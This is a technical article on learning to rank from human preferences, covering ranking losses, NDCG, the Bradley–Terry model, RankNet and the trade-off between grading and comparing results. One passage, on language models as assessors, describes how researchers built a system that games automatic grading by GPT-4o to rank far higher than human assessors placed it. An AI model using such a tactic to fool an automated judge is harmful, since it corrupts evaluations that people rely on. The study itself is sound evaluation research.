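# Learning to rank from human preference data: pairwise losses, clicks, search, recommendation and reward models

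## The ranking task and the data it learns from

Learning to rank is a branch of machine learning in which a model learns from evidence of what people prefer and then puts new items in order, such as web pages for a search query, products for a shopper or films for a viewer. A closely related training method now produces models that score the answers of language models. The field developed around document search, and most of its vocabulary comes from there.

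A ranking is made for a context, such as a search query, a user, or a prompt to a language model. An earlier step supplies the candidate items. A scoring model, or ranker, gives each candidate a score for that context, and the system sorts the candidates from highest to lowest score. Liu (2009), in *Learning to Rank for Information Retrieval*, describes the ranker's input as a list of features computed from the query and the document together. Typical features are how often the query's words occur in the document, the output of an older word-matching formula such as BM25, and a measure of how many links lead to the page. Training determines how the ranker combines these features. The search data that Yahoo released for a public contest in 2010 had 700 of them (Chapelle and Chang, 2011, *Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview*).

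In principle a model could instead take two documents at once and pick the better one. Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, decided against this because it would be too slow in many applications. Their queries, from a commercial search engine, had up to 1,000 candidates each. Ranking 1,000 candidates requires 1,000 scores, whereas comparing every pair requires 499,500 comparisons. Pairwise judgments can also be inconsistent, putting X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X, so that no sorted list agrees with all of them. Giving each document a single score avoids this problem because scores can always be sorted.

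The person searching sees the ranked list but not the scores that produced it. Adding 100 to every score for a query does not change the list. Burges and colleagues therefore trained their model only on differences between scores, so that it would not have to learn an overall level that has no effect. Scores also do not need to mean the same thing from one query to the next, since a document competes only with the other candidates for its own query. The absolute score does matter when something other than the sort uses it, such as a rule that hides every result below some threshold. Scores from a ranker trained purely on order are a poor basis for such a rule.

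### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback consists of judgements that people make on request. An assessor might read a query and a page and assign a grade. Yahoo's editors chose among five grades, from "bad" to "perfect", which the company stored as 0 to 4. An assessor might also choose the better of two pages, or put a whole group in order. Grades are easy to convert into comparisons, because if page X has grade 3 and page Y has grade 1, then X beats Y. But as Liu notes, it is not obvious how to get a grade for a single page from a comparison.

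Implicit feedback is behaviour recorded during use, such as clicks, skips, viewing time and purchases. If a user passes over the second link on a results page and clicks the third, this suggests that the third suited the query better. In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002), Thorsten Joachims of Cornell University argued for using such evidence. He pointed out that users rarely agree to rate results, whereas major search engines receive millions of queries a day and can log the clicks at almost no cost. But a click also depends on what the engine displayed and where, so a page may have no clicks simply because nobody reached it.

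### A running example, and how to measure a list

For example, an assessor might grade three documents for one query, giving A grade 2, B grade 1 and C grade 0. If the ranker scores them 1, 2 and 0, it wrongly ranks B first.

| Document | Grade | Model's score | Position in the list | Correct position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

How bad is this list? The usual answer is a measure called discounted cumulative gain, or DCG. Each document contributes a gain that grows with its grade, and a discount shrinks the gain the lower the document stands. In the form that web search commonly uses, for the first $k$ positions,

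$$\mathrm{DCG@}k=\sum_{r=1}^{k}\frac{2^{g_r}-1}{\log_2(r+1)},$$

where $g_r$ is the grade of the document at position $r$. Grades 2, 1 and 0 give gains of 3, 1 and 0. The divisors for positions 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 1.585 and 2. The model's list B, A, C therefore has a DCG of 1/1 + 3/1.585 + 0/2 = 2.893. The best possible list, A, B, C, has 3/1 + 1/1.585 + 0/2 = 3.631.

Dividing the first figure by the second gives normalised DCG, or NDCG, which is 0.797 here. This puts every query's score on a scale from 0 to 1, whether the query has two good documents or fifty. An evaluation then averages the scores over queries, so each query counts equally and one very bad score cannot dominate the result.

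The measure comes from Järvelin and Kekäläinen of the University of Tampere, who published it in full in 2002 in *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation of IR Techniques*. Search evaluations at the time mostly sorted documents into relevant and irrelevant, and the bar for relevance could be very low. In TREC, a long-running series of such evaluations, one pertinent sentence was enough. Järvelin and Kekäläinen objected that this gave a marginal document as much credit as an excellent one. Their formula differs from the one above. It uses the raw grade as the gain, divides it by the logarithm of the position, and applies no discount at positions below the base of the logarithm. With base 2, the first two positions therefore count in full, and the faulty list B, A, C scores a perfect 1.0 at any cutoff of two or more. Published NDCG figures are therefore comparable only if they come from the same variant.

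Reciprocal rank, a cruder measure, is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant document, and mean reciprocal rank is its average over queries. It treats each document as either relevant or not, so its value in the example depends on which grades count as relevant. If grade 1 is enough, the first relevant document is B at position 1, and the value is 1. If only grade 2 counts, the first relevant document is A at position 2, and the value is 0.5. Documents below the first relevant one have no effect, which suits a user who wants one particular page better than a user who wants to read around a subject.

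Pairwise accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons that the model orders as people did. Of the three pairs in the example, the model gets A over C and B over C right and A over B wrong, so its accuracy is 2/3. Joachims used a rescaled version, Kendall's tau, which subtracts the share of wrong pairs from the share of right ones and comes to 1/3 here.

Pairwise accuracy does not depend on where in the list an error occurs. Suppose another ranker produced A, C, B. It also has one pair wrong out of three, this time at the bottom, so its pairwise accuracy is also 2/3, but its NDCG is 0.964, compared with the first ranker's 0.797. Anyone who expects readers to look mainly at the first result will much prefer the second ranker.

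### Pointwise, pairwise and listwise losses

A training loss is a number that measures how wrong the model is, and training adjusts the model to reduce this number. Researchers sort ranking losses into three families by how many items each calculation includes.

A pointwise loss takes one item at a time. The simplest treats the grade as a target number and squares the error. A should have scored 2 but scored 1, so its squared error is 1. B should have scored 1 but scored 2, which adds another 1. C has no error, so the total loss is 2. If the scores had been 12, 11 and 10, the order would have been perfect, but the loss would have been 300. Liu similarly objects that a grade is a qualitative label and that there is often no good reason to match it as an exact number. Still, a model that predicts every grade closely will also rank well, and Cossock and Zhang, whose proof Liu reports, showed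 that the squared error bounds the shortfall in NDCG.

Pairwise losses depend on the difference between two scores in the same context. A common choice is the hinge loss, which is zero when the preferred item leads by at least 1 and otherwise equals the amount by which the lead falls short of 1. Suppose the correct order is A, B, C, but A trails B by 1 and leads C by 1. The loss is 2 for A and B, and zero for the other two pairs, which have leads of 1 and 2. If A, B and C instead scored 12, 11 and 10, the total loss would be zero. Pairwise losses don't account for position, because two scores alone don't show whether the pair is at the top or the bottom of the list.

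A listwise loss is computed from all the candidates of a context together. The obvious choice, 1 minus NDCG (0.203 in the example), is hard to train with because NDCG depends on the scores only through the sorted order. Raising A's score from 1 to 1.9 leaves NDCG at 0.797, and raising it past 2 makes NDCG jump to 1. Most training methods improve a model by following the slope of the loss, but the slope of this loss is either zero or undefined, as Burges, Ragno and Le note in *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions*. Some listwise methods therefore replace the measure with a smooth approximation, while others leave it out of training and penalise the distance between the model's list and the correct one.

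There is some reason to doubt Liu's conclusion that the listwise approach seemed to be the most effective. Liu based it on LETOR, a collection of public test sets. Chapelle and Chang observe that the individual sets in the version of LETOR they examined had between 50 and 106 queries, too few to establish significant differences between algorithms, and that results can differ on larger data sets. They cite a listwise method called SoftRank, which beat plain squared error by 15.8% in NDCG on TREC data but did no better than squared error on its developers' own web search data.

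All three families usually train the same kind of ranker, one that scores each item separately. Their names describe the loss used in training, and the trained rankers work the same way.

### The Bradley–Terry model

People comparing two items do not always give the same answer, so learning from comparisons requires a model of how two scores lead to an uncertain choice. The standard model comes from psychology and statistics, and Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traces it to Thurstone, who proposed in 1927 that each item has a fixed location on a scale of sensation. In this model, a person comparing two items receives an impression of each, with normally distributed noise, and reports which impression was stronger.

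Bradley and his colleague Milton Terry proposed a simpler formula in 1952. Each item $i$ has a positive worth $\pi_i$, and the probability that it beats item $j$ is its share of their combined worth. With the logarithm of the worth as the score $s_i$, this becomes

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}.$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. In the running example, the model's scores imply a probability of 0.881 that a person prefers B to C, 0.731 that they prefer A to C, and 0.269 that they prefer A to B. Adding a constant to all the scores leaves these probabilities unchanged. Doubling the scores keeps the order the same but raises the probability for A over C from 0.731 to 0.881. Under this model, the size of the gap between two scores indicates how consistently people would choose one item over the other.

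The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already published the formula in 1929, for chess tournaments. According to Bradley, it gives results very close to Thurstone's in practice. Bradley's own interest came from taste tests, where tasting many samples at once tires the senses and there is no natural unit of measurement. One of his examples has four versions of a product and 372 comparisons, none of them between the third version and the fourth. The fitted worths are 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143, so the model still predicts that the third version should beat the fourth about 62% of the time.

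The model can make that prediction because it assumes a great deal. Ten items form 45 pairs, and a model with no assumptions would need a separate probability for each, while Bradley–Terry needs only nine free numbers. If people prefer X to Y with probability 0.6 and Y to Z with probability 0.6, the model implies that they prefer X to Z with probability 0.69. Real preferences may not fit this pattern, and if majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, no set of scores can reproduce them. Bradley found that the model usually fitted well in food and consumer testing. When it failed, one item often had a characteristic that the others lacked, and judges may have been responding to that whenever the item appeared. Burges and colleagues used the same logistic formula but called the assumption of underlying worths "overly restrictive", since no finite worths can represent even a ranking that everyone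 agrees on with certainty.

### From ranking SVM to reward models

Norbert Fuhr was fitting regressions to relevance labels in 1989, but current practice grew out of methods that learn from pairs. Herbrich and colleagues published a pairwise method in 2000 based on the support vector machine, a classifier that seeks the widest possible gap between two classes. Joachims's ranking SVM applied the idea to clicks in 2002. Microsoft's researchers and web search team began working together on relevance in 2004. Their first ranker was RankNet, a neural network trained on the logistic pair probability, which Burges and colleagues described in 2005. The collaboration produced three generations of web search rankers, according to Microsoft's *RankNet* retrospective. LambdaMART, a descendant of RankNet built from decision trees, won the main track of Yahoo's 2010 contest (Burges 2010, *From RankNet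 to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*). The default ranking objective in XGBoost, a widely used open-source library, is based on LambdaMART. Developers of language models later applied the logistic pair loss to model responses. People choose between two responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the chosen response the higher score.

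## Collecting explicit judgements: grades or comparisons

Search evaluations have mostly collected explicit judgements as grades. Nobody can grade every document for every query, so the organisers first build a pool of documents likely to be relevant. In TREC, as Liu describes, they merge the top 100 documents from each participating system, and an assessor judges about 1,500 documents per query. Evaluations usually count anything outside the pool as irrelevant, so a later system gets no credit for finding a relevant document that nobody judged.

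Written guidelines define the grades. *Assessing top-k preferences* (Clarke, Vtyurina and Smucker, 2020) reproduces the guidelines from a 2019 TREC track in which systems answered questions with short passages. Assessors gave a passage a 4 if it contained everything needed to answer the question and little else, a 2 if it answered the question but was mainly about something else, and a 0 if it was unrelated. They graded 29,350 passages for 173 questions.

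Five grades are too few to separate the best results when the systems are good. For the question "What foods contain high levels of iron?", 55 passages earned the top grade. One listed nine kinds of food, while another was only about broccolini. Either could pass as an answer on its own, but the list is clearly better when the two are compared. NDCG treats all 55 as equal, and a ranker trained on these grades never learns to put the list first.

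### The "Here or There" experiment

The alternative is to show an assessor two results and ask which is better. In *Here or There*, Carterette, Bennett and colleagues (2008) tested whether people find this easier than grading. Six Microsoft employees experienced in judging web pages worked on 51 queries from the company's search logs. For each query, the researchers took the top five pages from three search engines, which gave 11.9 different pages on average. Some assessors graded the pages on a five-point scale from Bad to Perfect, some chose between two pages, and some chose between two pages but could also say they "definitely" preferred one. No assessor saw the same query twice. Assessors comparing pages could not declare a tie, but they could mark a page as Bad and not see it again.

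The assessors often disagreed about grades. When one of them graded a page Good, the middle grade, another chose Good only 29% of the time and Fair 35% of the time. When they compared two pages directly, a second assessor confirmed the first one's preference about 76% of the time. To compare the two methods fairly, the researchers also derived preferences from the grades, breaking ties with a coin flip. Assessors agreed on these derived preferences only about 66% of the time.

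This advantage depends partly on the coin flip, because two assessors who gave a pair of pages the same grade might still have agreed on the better one if asked. Carterette and colleagues therefore tried other assumed rates of agreement on these tied pairs. Direct comparisons stayed significantly ahead at rates up to about 70%, but grades did better above 80%. The lower rates seem more plausible, since agreement on all direct comparisons was only about 76%, and pages with equal grades are presumably harder to separate than most.

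Letting assessors say they "definitely" preferred a page added little. When one assessor chose this option, another chose it for the same page at most a quarter of the time. People seem to agree much more on which page is better than on how much better it is.

Comparisons were also faster, with a median of 2.87 seconds against 6.33 for a grade. This was partly because the preferred page stayed on the screen, so the assessor usually had only one new page to read. But a comparison still took only 3.89 seconds when a page appeared for the first time.

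Hui and Berberich (2021), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, got a different result on speed with paid crowd workers. Comparisons took an average of 34.2 seconds and grades 24.2, including reading time. Workers made the decision itself slightly faster for comparisons, but they spent most of their time reading, and a comparison requires reading two pages. Agreement was still higher for comparisons, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.498 against 0.170 for grades, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

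### The cost of judging 20 results

Grading 20 results takes 20 judgements, while comparing every pair takes 20 × 19 / 2 = 190. An assessor can sort the results with far fewer comparisons by comparing each new result with the middle of the list so far, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. The twentieth result needs at most five comparisons, and the whole list needs at most 69. If only the best five matter, a knockout tournament needs even fewer comparisons. Clarke and colleagues give an upper limit of $n+(k-1)\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ comparisons for finding the top $k$ of $n$ results, which is 40 here.

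| Method for 20 results | Judgements | Time at Carterette and colleagues' speeds | Time at Hui and Berberich's speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade each result | 20 | 2 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Compare every pair | 190 | 9 minutes | 108 minutes |
| Sort the whole list | up to 69 | 3 minutes | 39 minutes |
| Find the top five | up to 40 | 2 minutes | 23 minutes |

These times assume one judgement per item or pair, so using several assessors multiplies them. Yan, Craswell and colleagues (2022), in *Human Preferences as Dueling Bandits*, paid just under 36 cents per usable comparison. At that price, three judgements on each of the 190 pairs would cost about $205 per query.

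Grades also produce many training pairs from few judgements. If the 20 results fall evenly into five grades, 160 of the 190 pairs have different grades, so 20 judgements produce 160 comparisons. The other 30 pairs have equal grades and so give no comparison, even between the best results. Carterette and colleagues point out that direct comparisons would fill these gaps for pairwise methods such as RankNet, but they left open whether this produces more robust rankers. *A Test Collection of Preference Judgments* (Carterette, Bennett and Chapelle, 2008) provides direct comparisons for part of the LETOR data to support such research.

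Sorting saves work by skipping comparisons whose results can be inferred. If A beats B and B beats C, it places A above C without a direct comparison. This assumes that preferences are transitive. Carterette and colleagues found that this held for over 99% of triplets when a single person judged each triplet. Hui and Berberich combined the votes of at least three crowd workers on each pair and found that 96% of triples were transitive, compared with the 75% expected from coin flips. A sort that makes no redundant comparisons can't detect the few cycles that occur. It also can't detect a mistaken answer, and a single mistake can put a result in the wrong half of the list.

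Carterette and colleagues reduced the work further by assuming that every other page is preferred to a page marked Bad. Combined with sorting, this cut the number of comparisons for 15 pages from 105 to about 40. They reduced it to about 15 by asking only for comparisons that could still change which of two search engines was judged better. But they caution that someone collecting judgements to train a ranker may not want to stop so early.

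### Ties, cycles and disagreement

Letting assessors say that two results are equally good makes the data harder to use. When Hui and Berberich offered the option, workers chose it 39% of the time and their agreement fell to a kappa of 0.253. Workers differed in how large a difference had to be to count. Ties also aren't always transitive. A may be too close to B to separate, and B too close to C, while A is noticeably better than C. Among triples with at least two ties, only 32% were transitive.

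Yan and colleagues therefore asked people to choose every time, even when the difference was small. For one of their questions, "Who is Jaffe?", two of the best passages were clear biographies of two different actors of that name. One person's choice between them is close to arbitrary, but if many people choose, the votes will split about evenly, which shows that neither passage is much better.

Cycles can arise even when every assessor is consistent. Suppose one assessor ranks three results A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If the majority decides each pair, the training data will contain a cycle.

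It is better to record how the votes split. Yan and colleagues describe a comparison as a probability $q_{ij}$ that a person prefers result $i$ to result $j$. If three of five assessors prefer X, the training label for X over Y can be 0.6 instead of 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label of 0.6 corresponds to a score difference of about 0.41, whereas a label of 1 keeps pushing the scores further apart. In the cycle above, each pair has a label of 2/3, and the Bradley–Terry model fits best when all three results have the same score, which is a reasonable summary of a group with no overall favourite.

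A small number of votes gives only a rough estimate of this probability. If 60% of people prefer X, three randomly chosen assessors will still be unanimous 28% of the time. Yan and colleagues collected a second round of judgements on the finalists for 50 questions, and the two rounds shared a best answer on only 22 of them.

Some disagreement is also error. Yan and colleagues added three test pairs to every ten real ones, each containing a known good answer and an off-topic passage, and discarded the work of anyone who got fewer than 75% of the test pairs right. Checks like this remove careless workers but keep real differences of opinion, which training data should preserve.

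### Grading first, then comparing the best

Clarke and colleagues combined grades with comparisons. They used existing grades for 173 questions to keep only the best passages for each, which left 2,673 passages. Crowd workers then made 15,349 comparisons to find the top five for each question, at a total cost of $3,880.

This revealed a real difference between systems that the grades had hidden. One of the track's best systems used BERT, a neural language model. Under NDCG at three positions, it scored 15% higher than a system built on traditional methods, but the difference was not statistically significant. Clarke and colleagues then measured how closely each system's list matched an ideal list with the preferred answers on top. On this measure the neural system led by 97%, with a p-value below one in a million. The two percentages can't be compared because they come from different measures,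 so the evidence for a real difference is the change in significance.

The method has weaknesses too. The researchers' own choice of best answer for each question matched the crowd's only 36% of the time, although it was in the crowd's top five 82% of the time. Nearly a third of the crowd's winning answers had received less than the highest grade given for that question, so keeping only the top-graded answers at the first stage would have eliminated them.

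### Language models as assessors

A large language model can also assign grades when prompted with a query, a passage and instructions much like those for a human assessor. According to *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026), Thomas and colleagues at Microsoft's Bing reported that labels produced this way were comparable to those of TREC assessors and substantially better than those of crowd workers. In 2024 Upadhyay and colleagues reproduced Bing's method as UMBRELA, an open-source tool based on GPT-4o. Researchers now use UMBRELA as a reference point. For example, *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) uses it as a baseline to measure how judgements change when the prompt assigns the model a particular assessor's role.

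*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay and colleagues, 2024) ranked the systems participating in TREC 2024 once by human grades and once by UMBRELA's. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.89, so they disagreed on about 5.5% of pairs of systems. Having people refine UMBRELA's grades did not appear to improve the match. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA could replace fully manual judgements for ranking systems. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli and colleagues, 2023) had already found a tau of 0.86 with the older GPT-3.5, but argued against abandoning human assessment.

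Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reanalysed the TREC results. Among the 20 best systems, tau fell to 0.51, so the two sets of grades ranked about 24% of system pairs in opposite orders. This matters because a new method has to be shown to improve on the best existing ones. But the figure is hard to interpret, because any two sets of judgements will disagree more about systems that are close together, and human assessors had graded only 27 queries. Clarke and Dietz accept that noise may explain some of the difference.

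Their evidence that systems can game automatic grading is stronger. Clarke's team had entered a system in the track to exploit such grading. The system gathered the top passages from 15 preliminary rankings, had GPT-4o grade them and compare the best ones in pairs, and sorted them by the results. It ranked 5th under UMBRELA's grades but 28th under human grades.

Honest participants could cause the same problem by using a language model as the last step of their ranker. Ian Soboroff, a co-author of the TREC study, had argued against relying on such labels because "retrieval and evaluation are the same problem". A program that can tell which documents are relevant is a ranker, and using it as the judge assumes that no other ranker can do better. Clarke and Dietz simulated the effect of every system at TREC 2024 re-sorting its results by UMBRELA's grades. The systems did improve according to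 human assessors' grades, but twelve of them had an NDCG above 0.95 under UMBRELA's grades and between 0.68 and 0.72 under the human ones. Among the top five, the rankings from the two sets of grades were closer to opposite than to identical, with a tau of −0.40.

Later results support part of the case for automatic grading. *Jev-as-a-Judge* reports that, on Brazilian Portuguese collections, language models' grades ranked systems much as human grades did under NDCG and mean reciprocal rank, even though the grades differed on individual documents. The rankings did not match under precision and recall in the top ten. Clarke and Dietz also grant that the model could not simply have memorised the answers for TREC 2024, because the queries were new. These results do not address circularity, because most of the systems compared did not use the judge as a component.

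A compromise is to collect a small number of human judgements where they help most. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) cites work in which small classifiers, trained on 64 to 256 human judgements per topic, agreed with assessors more than prompted language models did. The safest way to train a ranker is probably to have a model label most of the training data, then test the ranker on a separate set of queries judged by people. If the same model labels both sets, a rising test score may only mean that the ranker has learned to imitate that model.

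### Choosing a method and spotting bad labels

Given the costs, a simple rule is to grade every candidate first and count how many get the top grade. If those candidates fit into the positions that users look at, the grades are enough. Otherwise, the next step is to compare them with each other and get several opinions on each close pair. Clarke and colleagues suggest that three grades would do for the first step: answers the question, provides related information, or not relevant. Where no one can write a convincing grading scale, as with the style of two chatbot answers, comparisons are the better choice from the start.

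Some faults can be seen in the labels themselves. Warning signs include agreement near chance and a share of cyclic triples approaching the 25% that coin flips would produce. Identical documents provide another check. Yan and colleagues discovered by accident that their pools contained exact copies of winning passages. Nine of these 12 copies reached the top five and the other three dropped out earlier, which gives some idea of how often the procedure loses a good answer. It also helps to read the cases where most new assessors contradict an old label. Hui and Berberich found about 20 documents with apparent mistakes in TREC's labels this way, including a history of the internet graded highly relevant to the query "view my internet history".

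Another warning sign is that people prefer the ranker's results to the ones labelled correct. This happened with MS MARCO, a large collection of questions from Bing's logs. Its assessors saw ten passages at once and marked one that contained an answer, not necessarily the best one. In *Shallow pooling for sparse labels*, Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers to compare these labelled passages with the top results of a neural ranker that was already over a year old. On the 5,112 questions where the two differed, workers preferred the ranker's passage 2,996 times, or 59%. A new ranker could therefore score lower for returning better passages than the labelled ones. Yan and colleagues found a related problem in the TREC 2021 results, where the system that scored best on MS MARCO's labels ranked just below the median by people's preferences.

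## Training a scoring model with a pairwise loss

Grades and direct comparisons both supply pairs of items in which one should rank above the other for the same context. For each context in turn, the training algorithm lists the pairs, scores every item separately with the ranker, computes a penalty from the two scores in each pair, and adjusts the ranker's parameters slightly to reduce the total penalty. After enough passes over the data, the ranker should order most pairs correctly, including pairs of items that were not in the training data.

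The penalty depends only on the lead, which is the preferred item's score minus the other item's score. In the running example, the correct order is A, B, C, and the ranker scores them 1, 2 and 0. The lead is −1 for A over B, 1 for A over C and 2 for B over C.

A penalty of 1 for a negative lead and 0 for a positive one counts the misordered pairs. Like NDCG, this count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the slope can't guide training. Joachims also points out that minimising the count exactly is NP-hard, even for a ranker that adds up weighted features, so no efficient method is known. Practical methods therefore minimise a smoother penalty that is large whenever a pair is in the wrong order.

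### Hinge, exponential and logistic losses

The ranking SVM uses the hinge loss. Joachims gave each item a score $w\cdot\phi$, where $\phi$ is its list of features and $w$ a list of weights, and asked the preferred item in every pair to lead by at least 1. Usually no weights can satisfy every pair, so each pair also has a slack $\xi$, the amount by which its lead falls short. Training minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w\cdot w + C\sum_{\text{pairs}}\xi_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot(\phi_i-\phi_j)\ge 1-\xi_{ij},\;\; \xi_{ij}\ge 0.$$

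The first term keeps the weights small, and the constant $C$ sets the relative penalty for slack. A misordered pair has a slack of at least 1, so the total slack is at least the number of misordered pairs. The constraint shows that the method is an ordinary SVM classifier trained on differences between feature lists, so Joachims was able to adapt existing software. The problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

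RankBoost (Freund, Iyer and colleagues, 2003, *An Efficient Boosting Algorithm for Combining Preferences*) uses the exponential loss, $e^{-\text{lead}}$, and builds the ranker in rounds. Each round adds one crude rule, multiplied by its own weight. A rule might give a point to every item above some threshold on a single feature. The algorithm also keeps a weight for every pair. After each round it raises the weights of the pairs that the new rule ordered wrongly and lowers the weights of those it ordered correctly, so the pairs that are still wrong count more in choosing the next rule. If the pairs start with equal weights, each pair's weight stays proportional to $e^{-\text{lead}}$. With the scores in the running example, A over B would have 84% of the total weight.

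RankNet uses the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-\text{lead}})$, where $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The three losses are similar for pairs that are nearly right but differ greatly for pairs that are badly wrong.

| Lead of the preferred item | Hinge | Logistic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.313 | 0.368 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.693 | 1 |
| −1 | 2 | 1.313 | 2.718 |
| −5 | 6 | 5.007 | 148.4 |
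| −10 | 11 | 10.000 | 22,026 |

Training follows the slope of the loss, which therefore determines how much influence each pair has. The hinge loss has the same slope for every pair with a lead below 1. The slope of the logistic loss levels off towards 1 as the error grows, while the slope of the exponential loss is as large as the loss itself. A pair with a lead of −5 therefore has as much influence as 55 pairs with a lead of −1 under the exponential loss, but only 36% more influence than one such pair under the logistic loss.

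The choice of loss matters when some labels are wrong. If an assessor clicked the wrong button, a good ranker will give that pair a large negative lead, and training with the exponential loss will worsen the fit on many correctly labeled pairs to fix it. Burges and colleagues expected the logistic loss, which grows only linearly, to be more robust to noisy labels than a squared loss. In the "Here or There" experiment, a second assessor confirmed only about 76% of preferences, so the hinge and logistic losses seem safer for human comparisons. The exponential loss makes more sense when the labels are reliable and the hardest pairs are the ones that need improvement.

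The losses also differ for pairs that are already in the right order. The hinge loss is zero once the lead reaches 1, so the pair stops affecting training. The logistic loss never reaches zero, and a larger lead always lowers it, so the scores can grow without limit if the ranker can order every training pair correctly. To limit overfitting, Burges and colleagues tested the ranker on separate validation queries after each pass and kept the version with the best NDCG.

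### Deriving RankNet from the Bradley–Terry model

The logistic loss follows from the Bradley–Terry probability that item $i$ beats item $j$, $P_{ij}=1/(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)})$. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is the product of their separate probabilities. In the running example, the three correct preferences have probabilities of 0.269, 0.731 and 0.881, and their product is 0.173.

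Maximum likelihood means choosing the scores that make this product as large as possible. It is easier to work with the negative logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

$$-\log\prod_{i\text{ beats }j}P_{ij}=\sum_{i\text{ beats }j}\log\bigl(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\bigr).$$

Each term is RankNet's loss for one pair. In the example, the losses are 1.313 for A over B, 0.313 for A over C and 0.127 for B over C, totalling 1.753. When Bradley analysed taste tests, he fitted a separate worth for each product, so his model could not score a new one. RankNet computes an item's score from its features, so it can score items that no assessor has judged. Recommenders trained by Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR) and reward models for language models use the same loss.

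The independence assumption fails for pairs made from grades. The three comparisons in the example come from three grades, and a mistaken grade for A would affect two of them. The loss still works for training, but the number of pairs overstates the amount of evidence.

For votes that split, the target $\bar P_{ij}$ is the share of assessors who preferred $i$, and the loss and its slope are

$$C_{ij}=-\bar P_{ij}\log P_{ij}-(1-\bar P_{ij})\log(1-P_{ij}),\qquad \frac{\partial C_{ij}}{\partial s_i}=P_{ij}-\bar P_{ij}=-\frac{\partial C_{ij}}{\partial s_j}.$$

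The slope is the predicted probability minus the target. Training moves scores against the slope, so it raises $s_i$ by an amount proportional to $\bar P_{ij}-P_{ij}$ and lowers $s_j$ by the same amount. If every assessor preferred $i$, this difference is $1-P_{ij}$, the probability that the ranker gave to the wrong outcome. If only 60% of assessors had preferred A to C in the example, the ranker's probability of 0.731 would be too high by 0.131, and training would move the two scores closer together in proportion to that error.

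### One push per item

An item usually belongs to several pairs, and the pushes from all of them add up.

| Pair | Lead | Loss | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | −1 | 1.313 | +0.731 | −0.731 | |
| A over C | 1 | 0.313 | +0.269 | | −0.269 |
| B over C | 2 | 0.127 | | +0.119 | −0.119 |
| Total | | 1.753 | +1.000 | −0.612 | −0.388 |

B should rank above C, but its total push is downwards because its lead over A is the largest error. The totals sum to zero, since every pair pushes one item up and another down by the same amount. If training could move the scores directly by these amounts, A, B and C would score 2.000, 1.388 and −0.388. The order would then be correct, and the total loss would fall to about 0.68.

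In practice, training can only move the scores by changing the ranker's parameters. Let $g_i$ be the total push on item $i$, and let $\eta$ be the step size. The change in a parameter $w_k$ is

$$\Delta w_k=\eta\sum_i g_i\,\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial w_k}.$$

The sum is over items, although the loss was a sum over pairs. For a neural network, finding how an item's score depends on the parameters requires a backward pass. This takes much more computation than adding up the pushes, which needs only simple arithmetic on the scores. So we can score every item once, add up the pushes, and run one backward pass per item.

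Burges reports that the first version of RankNet instead updated its parameters after every pair. Grouping the pushes by item reduced training time from nearly quadratic in the number of documents per query to nearly linear. The data in the original RankNet experiment contained 384,314 documents in 3,464,289 pairs, so each document appeared in about 18 pairs on average. Processing both documents in every pair would therefore take about 18 times as many backward passes as processing each document once. Burges calls the per-item sums lambdas and gives them the opposite sign to the pushes here.

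RankBoost has a similar shortcut. Freund and colleagues define an item's potential as the total weight of the pairs it should win minus the total weight of those it should lose, and RankBoost chooses each round's rule using only these potentials. When items are labelled only as relevant or irrelevant, the algorithm doesn't have to list pairs at all. The exponential loss for a pair, unlike the logistic loss, is the product of one factor for the relevant item and another for the irrelevant item, so the algorithm can store a weight for each item instead. With 10 relevant and 990 irrelevant items, it stores 1,000 weights instead of 9,900.

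### What pairing discards

In a pairwise loss, any constant added to every score in a context cancels, which is useful when something shifts all the labels in a context equally. For example, if one assessor grades strictly, another grades generously, and each handles different queries, a pointwise loss trains the ranker to predict the difference between the assessors, whereas a pairwise loss cancels that difference as long as the strict assessor lowers every grade by about the same amount.

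The disadvantage of a pairwise loss is that the scores are uncalibrated. Suppose two results for one query are excellent and score −1 and −2, while two results for another query are useless and score 5 and 4. A pairwise loss does not penalize this difference between queries, but a rule that hides results scoring below zero would hide the excellent results and show the useless ones. A single correction fitted afterwards to all queries may not fix this, because each query can have a different offset. If the product needs a threshold, it is better to add some pointwise loss during training or use a separate model of absolute relevance.

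For the same reason, pairwise training can't learn a separate weight for a feature that is the same for every item in a context, such as query length. In a linear ranker, the feature cancels out of every score difference. A neural network can still use it in combination with other features, for example to give word matches more weight when the query is short.

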